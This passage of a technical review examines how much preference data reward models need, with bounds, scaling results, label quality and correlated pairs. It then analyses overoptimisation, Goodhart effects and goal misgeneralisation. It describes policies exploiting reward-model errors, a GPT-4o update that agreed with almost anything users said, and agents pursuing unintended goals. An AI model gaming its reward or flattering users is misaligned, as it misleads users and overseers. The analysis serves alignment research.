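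Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. In a language model, the features would be the numbers in the last layer before the output, and training would adjust only the weights on them. If θ* stands for the true weights and θ̂ for the maximum likelihood estimate, then with probability at least 1 − δ

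‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | Number of features |
| n | Number of comparisons |
| δ | Accepted chance that the bound fails |
| L | Largest possible length of a response's feature vector |
| B | Largest possible length of the weight vector |
| γ | 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)), which is small when scores can be far apart |
| λ | A small positive number that keeps the formula usable when the data never vary some features |
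| C | A constant that does not depend on the data |

The double bars measure error weighted by the matrix Σ_D + λI, rather than ordinary distance. Here Σ_D is the average of zzᵀ over the training pairs, z is the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is close to zero, the left-hand side is the typical error in the predicted score difference on the training pairs. The bound falls in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

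A small average error on the training pairs does not guarantee a good policy. To bound how far a policy falls short of the optimum, Zhu and colleagues multiply the error bound by a coverage term, which is large when the best responses have features that rarely varied in the training data. Their policy bound also requires pessimistic estimation. They construct problems with four options in which a policy trained without pessimism falls short by at least 0.1 on average, regardless of the number of comparisons.

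The bound is very loose for large pretrained networks. Pukdee and colleagues' reward models fit the theorem's setting because each had a single trained layer on top of a frozen language model, which had 8 billion parameters and 4,096 features. Each reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, so that LB is 1 and γ is 0.2, and if C is 1, the bound on the typical error is 3.3. Two scores can differ by at most 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing here, yet one of these models ranked 82.2% of test pairs correctly.

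One reason is that the bound treats every feature as equally important, although a pretrained model's features tend to vary together. Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful text usually occupy far fewer dimensions. If 50 directions carried nearly all the variation, the same calculation would give an error of 0.36. The bound also allows for the worst possible true reward, and because of γ, it loosens quickly as the range of scores grows. Raising LB from 1 to 5 multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 870. Ranking is also easier than the task the theorem covers, because a model's estimate of a score difference can be far off and still have the right sign.

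*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves a more recent bound that does not depend explicitly on the number of features. The policy's shortfall falls in proportion to n^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. The proof starts from stability, meaning how much the trained policy's results can change when one training example is replaced. If no single example matters much, the policy cannot have fitted many chance patterns in the sample.

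In their theorem, however, n counts prompts, and training uses the true reward instead of one learned from comparisons. The result therefore limits how much a policy can overfit its prompts, but not how much a reward model can overfit its labels. Li and colleagues also assume a linear reward and feature coverage, meaning that the part of any response's features missing from the training data shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The bound no longer includes the number of features, but it does include a ratio between the most and least varied directions, which could be enormous in a large network. They checked the rate in simulations with 24 and 32 features.

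### The 2,000-comparison threshold

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made some of the first measurements of how much data a reward model needs, in experiments with a gold reward model. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy models' loss was barely better than guessing, whether they had 3 million parameters or 3 billion. Above that number, every model improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger models did not need much less data to pass the threshold. This contradicted other results within OpenAI, so they warned that it might be an artefact of their setup.

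A small data set also means few training steps, which could have explained the poor results. To test this, the researchers trained for four epochs instead of one, and the gold score did not change. Training for one epoch on four times as much data took the same number of steps and did substantially better. The small data sets therefore gave poor results because they contained too little information. The labels contained no random noise, so this experiment cannot show how repeated passes over mistaken labels would affect the result.

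The threshold of 2,000 comparisons now looks specific to those models and that training method. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained newer models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward their policies reached rose smoothly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, with no obvious jump near 2,000.

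Some recent systems gain little from more than a few thousand training examples. *CDRRM* (2026) trained one model to write criteria for judging a response and another to apply them. The second model improved markedly as its training set grew from 1,000 to 3,000 samples, but not from 3,000 to 20,000. Training the criteria-writing model on 1,000 samples gave an average score of 85.6, and training it on 12,000 gave 86.0. The researchers think explicit criteria make the judging task much easier to learn. These systems write out their judgements, so the numbers may not apply to reward models that produce only a score.

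### What 15 million pairs improved

At the other extreme, Wang, Lin and colleagues (*WorldPM*, 2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of responses from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. In each pair, the response with more net votes counted as preferred. The models saw each pair only once, so they had little opportunity to memorise it through repetition.

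More data steadily reduced the loss on adversarial tests, which pair a good answer with one that looks good but is off-topic or contains a planted error. On questions with a correct answer, such as maths and coding problems, the largest model improved on all of the tests, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on harder ones, and the smallest improved on none. For models of every size, the loss on subjective preferences soon stopped falling or rose.

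Accuracy on held-out forum pairs kept improving, which suggests that the rise was not caused by overfitting. Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict between what forum voters like and what the subjective tests favour, particularly in style. With more data, the models relied less on length, while some of the tests favoured longer answers. If they are right, the problem is distribution shift, and more forum votes would not solve it. Adjusting for style helped the largest model overtake the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but results still did not improve with more data, and the researchers have not established why.

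On the forum data, the model's accuracy very early in training was already 82% on held-out pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly level, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. The model needed only a small sample to learn that voters usually prefer the longer answer, and it used most of the remaining data to learn the exceptions.

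Different data can still improve scores on subjective preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared models on a benchmark of choices made by chatbot users. The best earlier open models scored 64.2%, and the best model trained on the new curated data scored 79.8%. The new model may have scored higher because its training data, which came from more than 40 public sources, resemble chatbot conversations more closely than forum posts do.

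### Quality against quantity

Random labeling errors make each comparison less informative. If a share f of the labels are wrong at random, the majority's lead over an even split shrinks to 1 − 2f times its true size. The number of labels needed to detect a lead is inversely proportional to the square of that lead, so developers need about 2.8 times as many labels if 20% are wrong, and 25 times as many if 40% are wrong. In simulations with small networks, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also found that noisier labels led to worse choices at the same sample size.

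*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs from public data sets to a carefully chosen set of about 80,000 did not produce a better reward model than the original set alone. Random labeling mistakes alone probably cannot explain this result. Even if 40% of the added labels had been wrong at random, they would have been as informative as about 480,000 correct ones, several times the original set. More likely, the added labels were wrong in consistent ways or repeated what the model had already learned.

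An experiment with discarded pairs supports the first explanation. The researchers had used human labels, AI judges and reward models to decide which public labels to trust. When they reversed the labels on pairs that failed these checks and added the pairs to the training data, the average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Adding more pairs therefore helped once their labels were corrected. Reversing randomly wrong labels would not have made them useful.

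In a preliminary run on 16 million curated pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion, after training on 1.8% of the data (about 290,000 pairs). Most of the pairs were therefore unnecessary for beating the earlier open models, although the researchers measured this early in a long run and did not train a separate model on a small data set.

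Checking each label more carefully made a large difference. In one test, the starting model averaged 71.0. Adding pairs that people had checked using only the conversation and the two responses raised the average to 71.4, which is within the variation between similar subsets of the data. When the checkers also had guidelines for each pair, it rose to 72.1, and when they could also use search engines and run code, it reached 74.2. In a related test, filtering by AI judges without human examples added only 0.1 points.

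Other work has found that developers can use fewer comparisons if they select or weight them. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorted the pairs in a public data set by how robust their labels seemed, and a reward model trained only on the robust pairs produced a better policy than a model trained on the full set. *ResponseRank* (2025) kept the pairs but used agreement among annotators to estimate how strong each preference was. On one benchmark, it matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with about 30% fewer pairs. However, a filter that removes ambiguous pairs may also remove the rare exceptions that a reward model most needs to learn.

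Data sets of equal size can produce reward models with very different accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On RMB, a benchmark labelled mainly by GPT-4, accuracy was 76.7% with StackExchange, 66.1% with Quora and 59.5% with Reddit. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 75.0%, although the benchmark covers many other subjects.

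They also trained the model on three preference data sets of very different sizes. The last column repeats the smallest data set with a model first trained on the 15 million forum pairs. All scores are percentages, adjusted for style.

| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow (800,000) | HelpSteer2 after forum training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users' choices | 63.3 | 63.2 | 66.2 | 64.9 |
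| Maths | 70.7 | 72.1 | 76.6 | 76.0 |
| Attractive but wrong answers | 78.9 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 86.6 |
| Harmlessness | 72.7 | 69.7 | 62.9 | 74.0 |

The largest data set did best on maths but worst on harmlessness, where it scored ten points below the smallest. After forum training, 7,000 carefully labelled pairs came close to or beat 800,000 pairs on every test. The data sets differ in their prompts and judges as well as their size, so the table cannot isolate the effect of quantity. It does show that the number of pairs is a poor guide to how a reward model will perform.

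### Pairs that share a prompt or a judge

Hoeffding's inequality and the learning theorems assume independent samples, but preference pairs often share a prompt, a response or a judge. A ranking of nine responses produces 36 pairs, but there are only 362,880 possible rankings, so one ranking can carry at most 18.5 bits of information, about half as much as 36 independent labels. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of their bound for rankings split into pairs, in which n is the number of rankings rather than pairs.

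Developers can also keep prompts with many responses from dominating training. A ranking of nine responses has six times as many pairs as a ranking of four, so it would have six times as much weight if every pair counted equally. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, averaging the loss over the pairs from each prompt gives every prompt the same weight.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the effective size of a sample that comes in groups. If n pairs come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth

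n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent pairs. The formula applies exactly to averages such as held-out accuracy, and only roughly to training. Suppose each test prompt has 36 pairs, and whether the model gets one of them right has a correlation of 0.1 with whether it gets another right. Measuring accuracy to within two points then takes about 20,800 pairs instead of 4,600.

Adding pairs from the same prompts soon stops helping. The largest data set that Aouad and colleagues used had 300,000 pairs from only 1,000 prompts. At a correlation of 0.1, it would be equivalent to about 9,700 independent pairs, and more pairs from those prompts could never raise that number above 10,000. They enlarged their data sets by adding prompts with 300 pairs each, so the effect of more comparisons can't be separated from that of more prompts.

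Experiments on mathematics problems suggest that the variety of questions matters as well as the amount of data. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) trained reward models on up to 11,000 questions with up to 40 solutions each. For the same total number of solutions, more questions consistently worked better than more solutions per question. With 55,000 solutions, for example, 5 for each of 11,000 questions worked better than 40 for each of about 1,400. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) studied reward models that score each step of a solution. A model trained on 100,000 solutions, each to a different question, did better than one trained on 800,000 step labels covering only 12,000 problems. The labels in the two data sets also came from different sources, so variety may not be the only reason.

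Even independent pairs can be uninformative if the two responses are nearly the same. In the linear model, a pair's contribution to Σ_D grows with the square of the difference between its responses' features, and a judge's choice between similar responses is nearly random. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested this on pairs of responses that a gold model had ranked in the middle of ten. Reward models learned much more from pairs of responses to different prompts, but this advantage shrank when the responses to each prompt were already varied.

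*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) made pairs more informative by generating several responses and pairing the best one with another. With 16 responses per prompt, 2,048 pairs gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs made from two responses each. The smaller data set needed a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated responses, so this method makes sense when labels are the main expense.

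Training comparisons need to be relevant to the test responses as well as have a large contrast between the responses compared. Pukdee and colleagues measured both properties in their four training sets. SHP was the most closely related to the test distribution, but UltraFeedback gave better accuracy because its responses differed much more in reward.

Pairs labeled by the same judge reduce the effective sample size, just as pairs that share a prompt do. Suppose 40 judges label 2,500 pairs each, and results for the same judge have a correlation of 0.01. The 100,000 pairs then carry about as much information as 3,800 independent ones. Doubling every judge's workload would raise this to about 3,900, while doubling the number of judges would raise it to about 7,700. The calculation matters most when a reward model has to predict the preferences of people who did not label its training data.

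## What happens when a policy is optimised against a reward learned from limited data

Training a reward model on more comparisons reduces its errors but does not eliminate them, and a policy trained for high scores tends to find the responses that the model overrates. The policy's true reward therefore rises less than its score. With enough optimisation, the true reward may start to fall.

### How selection magnifies errors

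Suppose the true reward R of the starting policy's responses to a prompt is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model gives each response a score S = R + Z, where the error Z is independent of R and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance τ². The score of a randomly chosen response is right on average, but if we sample 16 responses and pick the one with the highest score, that score is too high on average, because a response is more likely to be picked if its error is positive.

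The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + τ²), so the winning score averages 1.77 × √(1 + τ²). To find the winner's true reward, write R as bS plus a remainder. The covariance of R and S is 1 and the variance of S is 1 + τ², so setting b = 1/(1 + τ²) makes the remainder uncorrelated with S. Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. Selecting a high score therefore leaves the remainder's average at zero, and

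E[R | S = s] = s / (1 + τ²)

| Error variance | Pairs ranked correctly | Average winning score | Average true reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.25 | 85% | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 75% | 2.50 | 1.25 |

When the reward model is noisier, the top-scoring candidate has a higher score but is actually worse. At an error variance of 1, developers who trusted the scores would expect a gain of 2.50 but get 1.25.

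Errors of this kind make the selected response's true reward fall short of its score, but selecting for higher scores never lowers the expected true reward, because the formula has expected true reward rising with score. At an error variance of 1, the best of 1,000 responses has an average score of 4.58 and an average true reward of 2.29. The average shortfall is 2.29, up from 1.25 for the best of 16, but the selected response is still better on average than the best of 16.

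*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on optimising flawed measurements, adds that independent errors, whatever their distribution, cannot make selection worse than choosing at random. The errors for better and worse responses come from the same distribution, so a better response is always at least as likely as a worse one to exceed a given score.

### What makes the true reward fall

For optimisation to leave a policy worse than it started, the errors have to depend on the quality of the response. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three responses, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting policy writes each of the two better responses 49% of the time and the worst one 2% of the time. The learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score. Suppose the spurious score is 1 for the worst response and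 0 for the others. The learned rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst response has the highest. Best-of-n sampling gives these averages:

| n | Chance of picking the worst response | Learned reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild selection by the learned reward improves true quality because it mostly replaces the middling response with the best one, but stronger selection lowers quality by picking out the rare bad response that the learned reward scores highly. The learned reward has a correlation of 0.82 with true quality on the starting policy's output, so an ordinary test would reveal little of this problem.

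True reward does not always rise and then fall when error depends on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, studied true rewards and errors that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. They prove that the average true reward of responses scoring above a high threshold is about (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times that threshold. The fraction is positive whenever the true reward varies more than the error, as they assume. If the error varies more and has a strong negative correlation with the true reward, the fraction can be negative, and selecting for higher scores then lowers the true reward from the start. Neither case produces a rise followed by a fall, which requires the relationship between score and quality to change as scores get higher.

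Limited data can cause such a change. A reward model learns rare kinds of response from few comparisons, so its errors on them are larger, as in the example where judges compared option 3 only once. Even if the errors average zero for every kind of response, the highest scores will come disproportionately from the rare kinds, because their scores vary most. The true reward falls if those responses are worse than the ones they displace. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a case in which unbiased errors occur only among responses of middling quality. Very strong selection then picks almost only those responses, although much better ones exist.

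### The curves in Gao and colleagues' experiments

In their experiments with a gold reward model, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Each method has its own values of α and β. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. It would return to zero at 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion samples. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

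Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small amounts of optimisation.

With larger reward models, the gold reward peaked higher and then fell more slowly. For reinforcement learning, the same value of α fitted reward models of every size, while β decreased as they grew. Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it performed better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

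Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and it also overoptimised at a higher divergence. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy score. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without raising the gold reward, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that the result for the penalty may depend on their training settings.

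They interpret α and β using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The regressional effect is the shortfall in the selection example, where part of a high score is luck. The extremal effect appears when optimisation reaches responses unlike the training data, where the score no longer tracks the true reward. For example, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

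Independent normal errors would produce only the regressional effect. The largest of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log n), and the KL divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n, so both the score and the true reward would rise in proportion to d. With an error variance of 1, the slopes would be about 2 for the score and 1 for the true reward, and β would be zero. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the difference between the proxy score's slope and α to the regressional effect, and β mostly to the extremal effect.

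These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's top answer at n = 10 was a sponge. At n = 100 it was a muddled description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. That is higher than the gold score for the sponge, which is the riddle's usual answer, so the gold model is also an imperfect guide to what a person would want.

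### How heavy-tailed errors change the picture

True reward can fall from its peak even when the reward model's errors don't depend on quality. Suppose true rewards are normal with variance 1, and the reward model is exactly right except that it adds 10 points to a random 1% of responses. The response it scores highest out of n has an average true reward of 1.54 at n = 25, 0.83 at n = 200 and 1.50 at n = 1,000. With 200 responses, usually only a few are overrated, and one of them is chosen almost regardless of its quality. With 1,000, about ten are overrated, and the best of those is chosen.

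The true reward recovers because no error exceeds 10 points. Heavy-tailed errors have no such limit, so harder optimisation keeps finding larger ones. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. When errors and true rewards are both normally distributed, a very high score usually combines a fairly good response with a fairly large error, because an extreme value of either is so unlikely. If the errors are heavy-tailed instead, a very high score is more likely to come from a single enormous error.

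Kwa and colleagues prove a result about responses whose learned reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors in the learned reward are independent of the true reward and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true reward of these responses returns to the starting policy's average as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, because extreme optimisation yields no gain in true reward. If the errors have light enough tails and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward instead grows without limit.

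El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach a similar conclusion. They distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They estimate that when errors are thick-tailed, keeping a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. This threshold is nearly half of the candidates at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99.

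The KL penalty is also weaker when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose that under the starting policy, errors exceed t with probability t⁻³. A policy that raises the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% gains at least 10 points in average score, at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of errors above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 0.001% also gains at least 10 points, but at 0.0003 nats. By shifting probability toward ever rarer and larger errors, a policy could get an enormous score while staying almost identical to the starting policy, and its true reward would barely change.

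Best-of-n sampling limits this because it makes no response more than n times as likely. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 1% would take at least 10 million samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a certain class of reward distributions, the reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. The class includes some heavy-tailed distributions but not power laws.

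Reward models in use do not seem to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues used Starling, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, to score 16,000 responses from a chat model, and the scores were roughly normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have diverged from the chat model by 13 nats and gained only about 0.02 points.

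If errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality, the theorems would rule out the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues therefore suggest that errors depend on quality, so that features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse. This fits the extremal reading of β, but it is an inference from tests on different reward models. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had them. When errors depend on quality, lighter tails can make the true reward fall faster, as in a case Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed where worse responses tend to have larger errors.

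### A limit set by the number of comparisons

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a law in which the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence developers allow.

Their theoretical model has a large collection of responses with independent, normally distributed true rewards, all with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of the responses suitable. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, while the optimised policy can use the results of M comparisons. Its average gain Δ then satisfies

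Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain twice. For the limit set by K, it uses an inequality that holds for any quantity f and any two distributions P and Q:

average of f under P ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log(average of exp(f) under Q)

Let P be the optimised policy, Q the starting policy, and f the amount by which the chosen response's reward exceeds the mean, multiplied by a positive number t. The starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so the last term is at most t²σ²/2. This gives tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

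The limit set by M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no evidence about the rest, whose average reward is the mean. The policy can therefore gain no more than it would by always picking the best suitable response among those compared. About 2pM of them are suitable. If Z is the excess reward of the best one, or zero if none is above the mean, the average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2). The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponential, so the average of Z is at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. Choosing t to minimise this bound gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

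If σ is 1 and p is 0.01, then 100,000 comparisons limit the gain to 3.90, and a million limit it to 4.45. Ten times as much data raises the limit by about 14%. Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound when the data set and budget are large. They rank √(2M) responses by comparing every pair, and the policy chooses the highest-ranked response from a random subset whose size depends on K. The gain grows at the same rate with noisy Bradley–Terry labels.

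The theorem limits the gain in true reward but does not imply that the reward will eventually fall. In the researchers' construction, the proxy score is the best possible estimate of each response's reward given the comparisons, so its average equals the true average for any policy that uses those comparisons. Optimising beyond the limit therefore brings no further gain but does no harm. A real reward model can be confidently wrong about responses it has little data on, so optimising against it can reduce the true reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a related model in which an agent maximises a proxy that carries a fixed amount of information about the true reward. A sufficiently limited agent does better than the existing baseline, but a sufficiently capable one causes a catastrophe.

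To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label pairs of responses from a smaller language model. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, for one epoch each. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and optimised against the proxies using best-of-n sampling and exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses to imitate the optimal policy under a KL penalty. They recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any amount of optimisation.

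The researchers fitted four formulas, each with two free parameters, to ten proxies in each setting. The table shows the share of variation (R²) that each formula explains in four of the settings.

| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
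| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Logarithmic growth clearly fits the results better than growth in proportion to M or √M, but the evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. For the smallest proxy, log M fits almost as well with exact labels and slightly better with noisy ones, and none of these differences is statistically significant. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √log M fits better by a small but significant margin. The two formulas are hard to distinguish because √log M is almost linear in log M over this range, deviating from a straight line by only about 4% of its total rise at the midpoint.

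The theorem also fits the experiment only loosely. It assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, but the proxies had to score new responses to new prompts. Taken literally, the model would predict no gain. The researchers did not measure the parameter p, which stands in for generalisation across prompts. The gold scores for individual prompts were also somewhat skewed rather than normal. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and policy training to future work.

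The law implies that developers should set K at about log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would justify 2.3 more nats, or about ten times as many samples in best-of-n. Without a value for p, developers can use the rule to adjust the budget as the data set grows, but not to choose the initial budget. With 300,000 comparisons, the rule gives 12.6 nats if p is 1 and 8.0 if p is 0.01. The fits in the table test the height of the peak rather than its location, so they support this rule only indirectly.

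### Whether overoptimisation is a kind of overfitting

Zhu and colleagues, who proposed iterative data smoothing, attribute both overfitting and overoptimisation to chance variation in sparse comparisons, as in their three-option example. If they are right, estimating rewards better from the same comparisons should reduce overoptimisation, and it did in their smoothing experiments. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of data.

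Mistaken labels cannot be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues' policies overoptimised even though the labels always agreed with the gold model. Training the reward models four times on the same comparisons did not lower the gold reward either, as it might have if memorising individual labels were the main problem. The reward models still learned from a finite sample, so other kinds of estimation error remain possible. Tien, He and colleagues' results with simulated robots are harder for Zhu and colleagues to explain, because the reward models predicted new comparisons almost as well as the ones they were trained on and still produced useless policies.

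Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, as do El-Mhamdi and Hoang. The proxy is performance on a finite sample, and the goal is performance on new examples. On this view, developers optimise against a flawed measure twice, first when they fit the reward model to the training pairs and again when they train a policy to score highly on that model. This explains why, in both failures, the measured quantity improves while performance on the goal gets worse.

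The classification does not identify which errors cause the fall, so it is hard to refute by experiment. A reward model that extrapolates badly could cause overoptimisation even if it had learned from unlimited data from the original distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also concede that their analysis does not explain overfitting in modern networks.

Lambert argues in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that overoptimisation is a problem with the metric, not with generalisation. Unlike an overfitted model, an overoptimised policy still scores well on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect what users want. Lambert's main example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew three days later because the model agreed with almost anything users told it. One of its reward signals came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. More ratings would have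 measured approval more precisely, but approval would still have been a poor measure of whether an answer was good.

That argument is weaker when the labels do measure the right thing. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model defined the goal and supplied every label, so the proxy was wrong only because it had learned that goal imperfectly. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, also lists overfitting of the reward model as a possible source of error, and says that which sources cause the failures is an open question.

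An Anthropic experiment that Lambert describes helps separate the two explanations. Researchers split a preference data set in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. They then optimised a policy against one model and scored it with both. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's score stopped appearing in the second's. A flaw in what the labels measured should have affected both models, because their data came from the same source. The divergence therefore points to errors specific to one sample or training run, which means the reward model failed to generalise. The experiment cannot detect flaws that both models share, so the policy's true reward may have stopped improving earlier.

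## When the trained policy itself learns the wrong objective

A policy can learn the wrong goal even if every reward it received in training was correct. Training selects a policy by its results in a limited set of situations, and several goals may fit those results equally well. If the situations change, the policy may keep its skills but use them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it.

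### What goal misgeneralisation means

A policy trained with a reward R shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little of R in a changed environment because it still acts capably but behaves as if it were maximising some other reward, R′. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) extends the definition to any learning system and adds that the policy must still be capable of the intended task in the new environment, meaning that a little further training or a different prompt would get it to do the task well. Otherwise, the failure is one of capability. In both definitions, a goal is just a task that describes what the policy does, so the network need not contain anything like a desire.

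Shah and colleagues tested an agent that showed both kinds of failure. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a 3D world, alongside a partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped the partner for one that took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. It did far worse than a random policy, even though it received its past rewards as an input.

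| Failure | Reward used in training | Results on new draws from the training distribution | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted reward model | Wrong in places | Can be good by the learned reward and poor by the true one | The policy seeks what the reward model overrates |
| Overfitted policy | Correct | Poor | The policy's skills fail in unfamiliar cases |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Correct | Good | After a shift, the policy's skills serve another goal |

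Developers can tell a faulty reward model from goal misgeneralisation by checking how the failed behaviour scores on the training reward. The simulated robot arm that spun instead of reaching for its target received a higher learned reward than a successful policy, so the reward model was at fault. A policy with a misgeneralised goal scores badly on its training reward when it fails.

### CoinRun with too few levels

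CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the right end. The coin is the only reward, and a program generates each level from a random seed. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed the game to measure overfitting in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They trained agents on fixed sets of levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, however many levels it had, and the researchers repeated each experiment five times.

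| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on fresh levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
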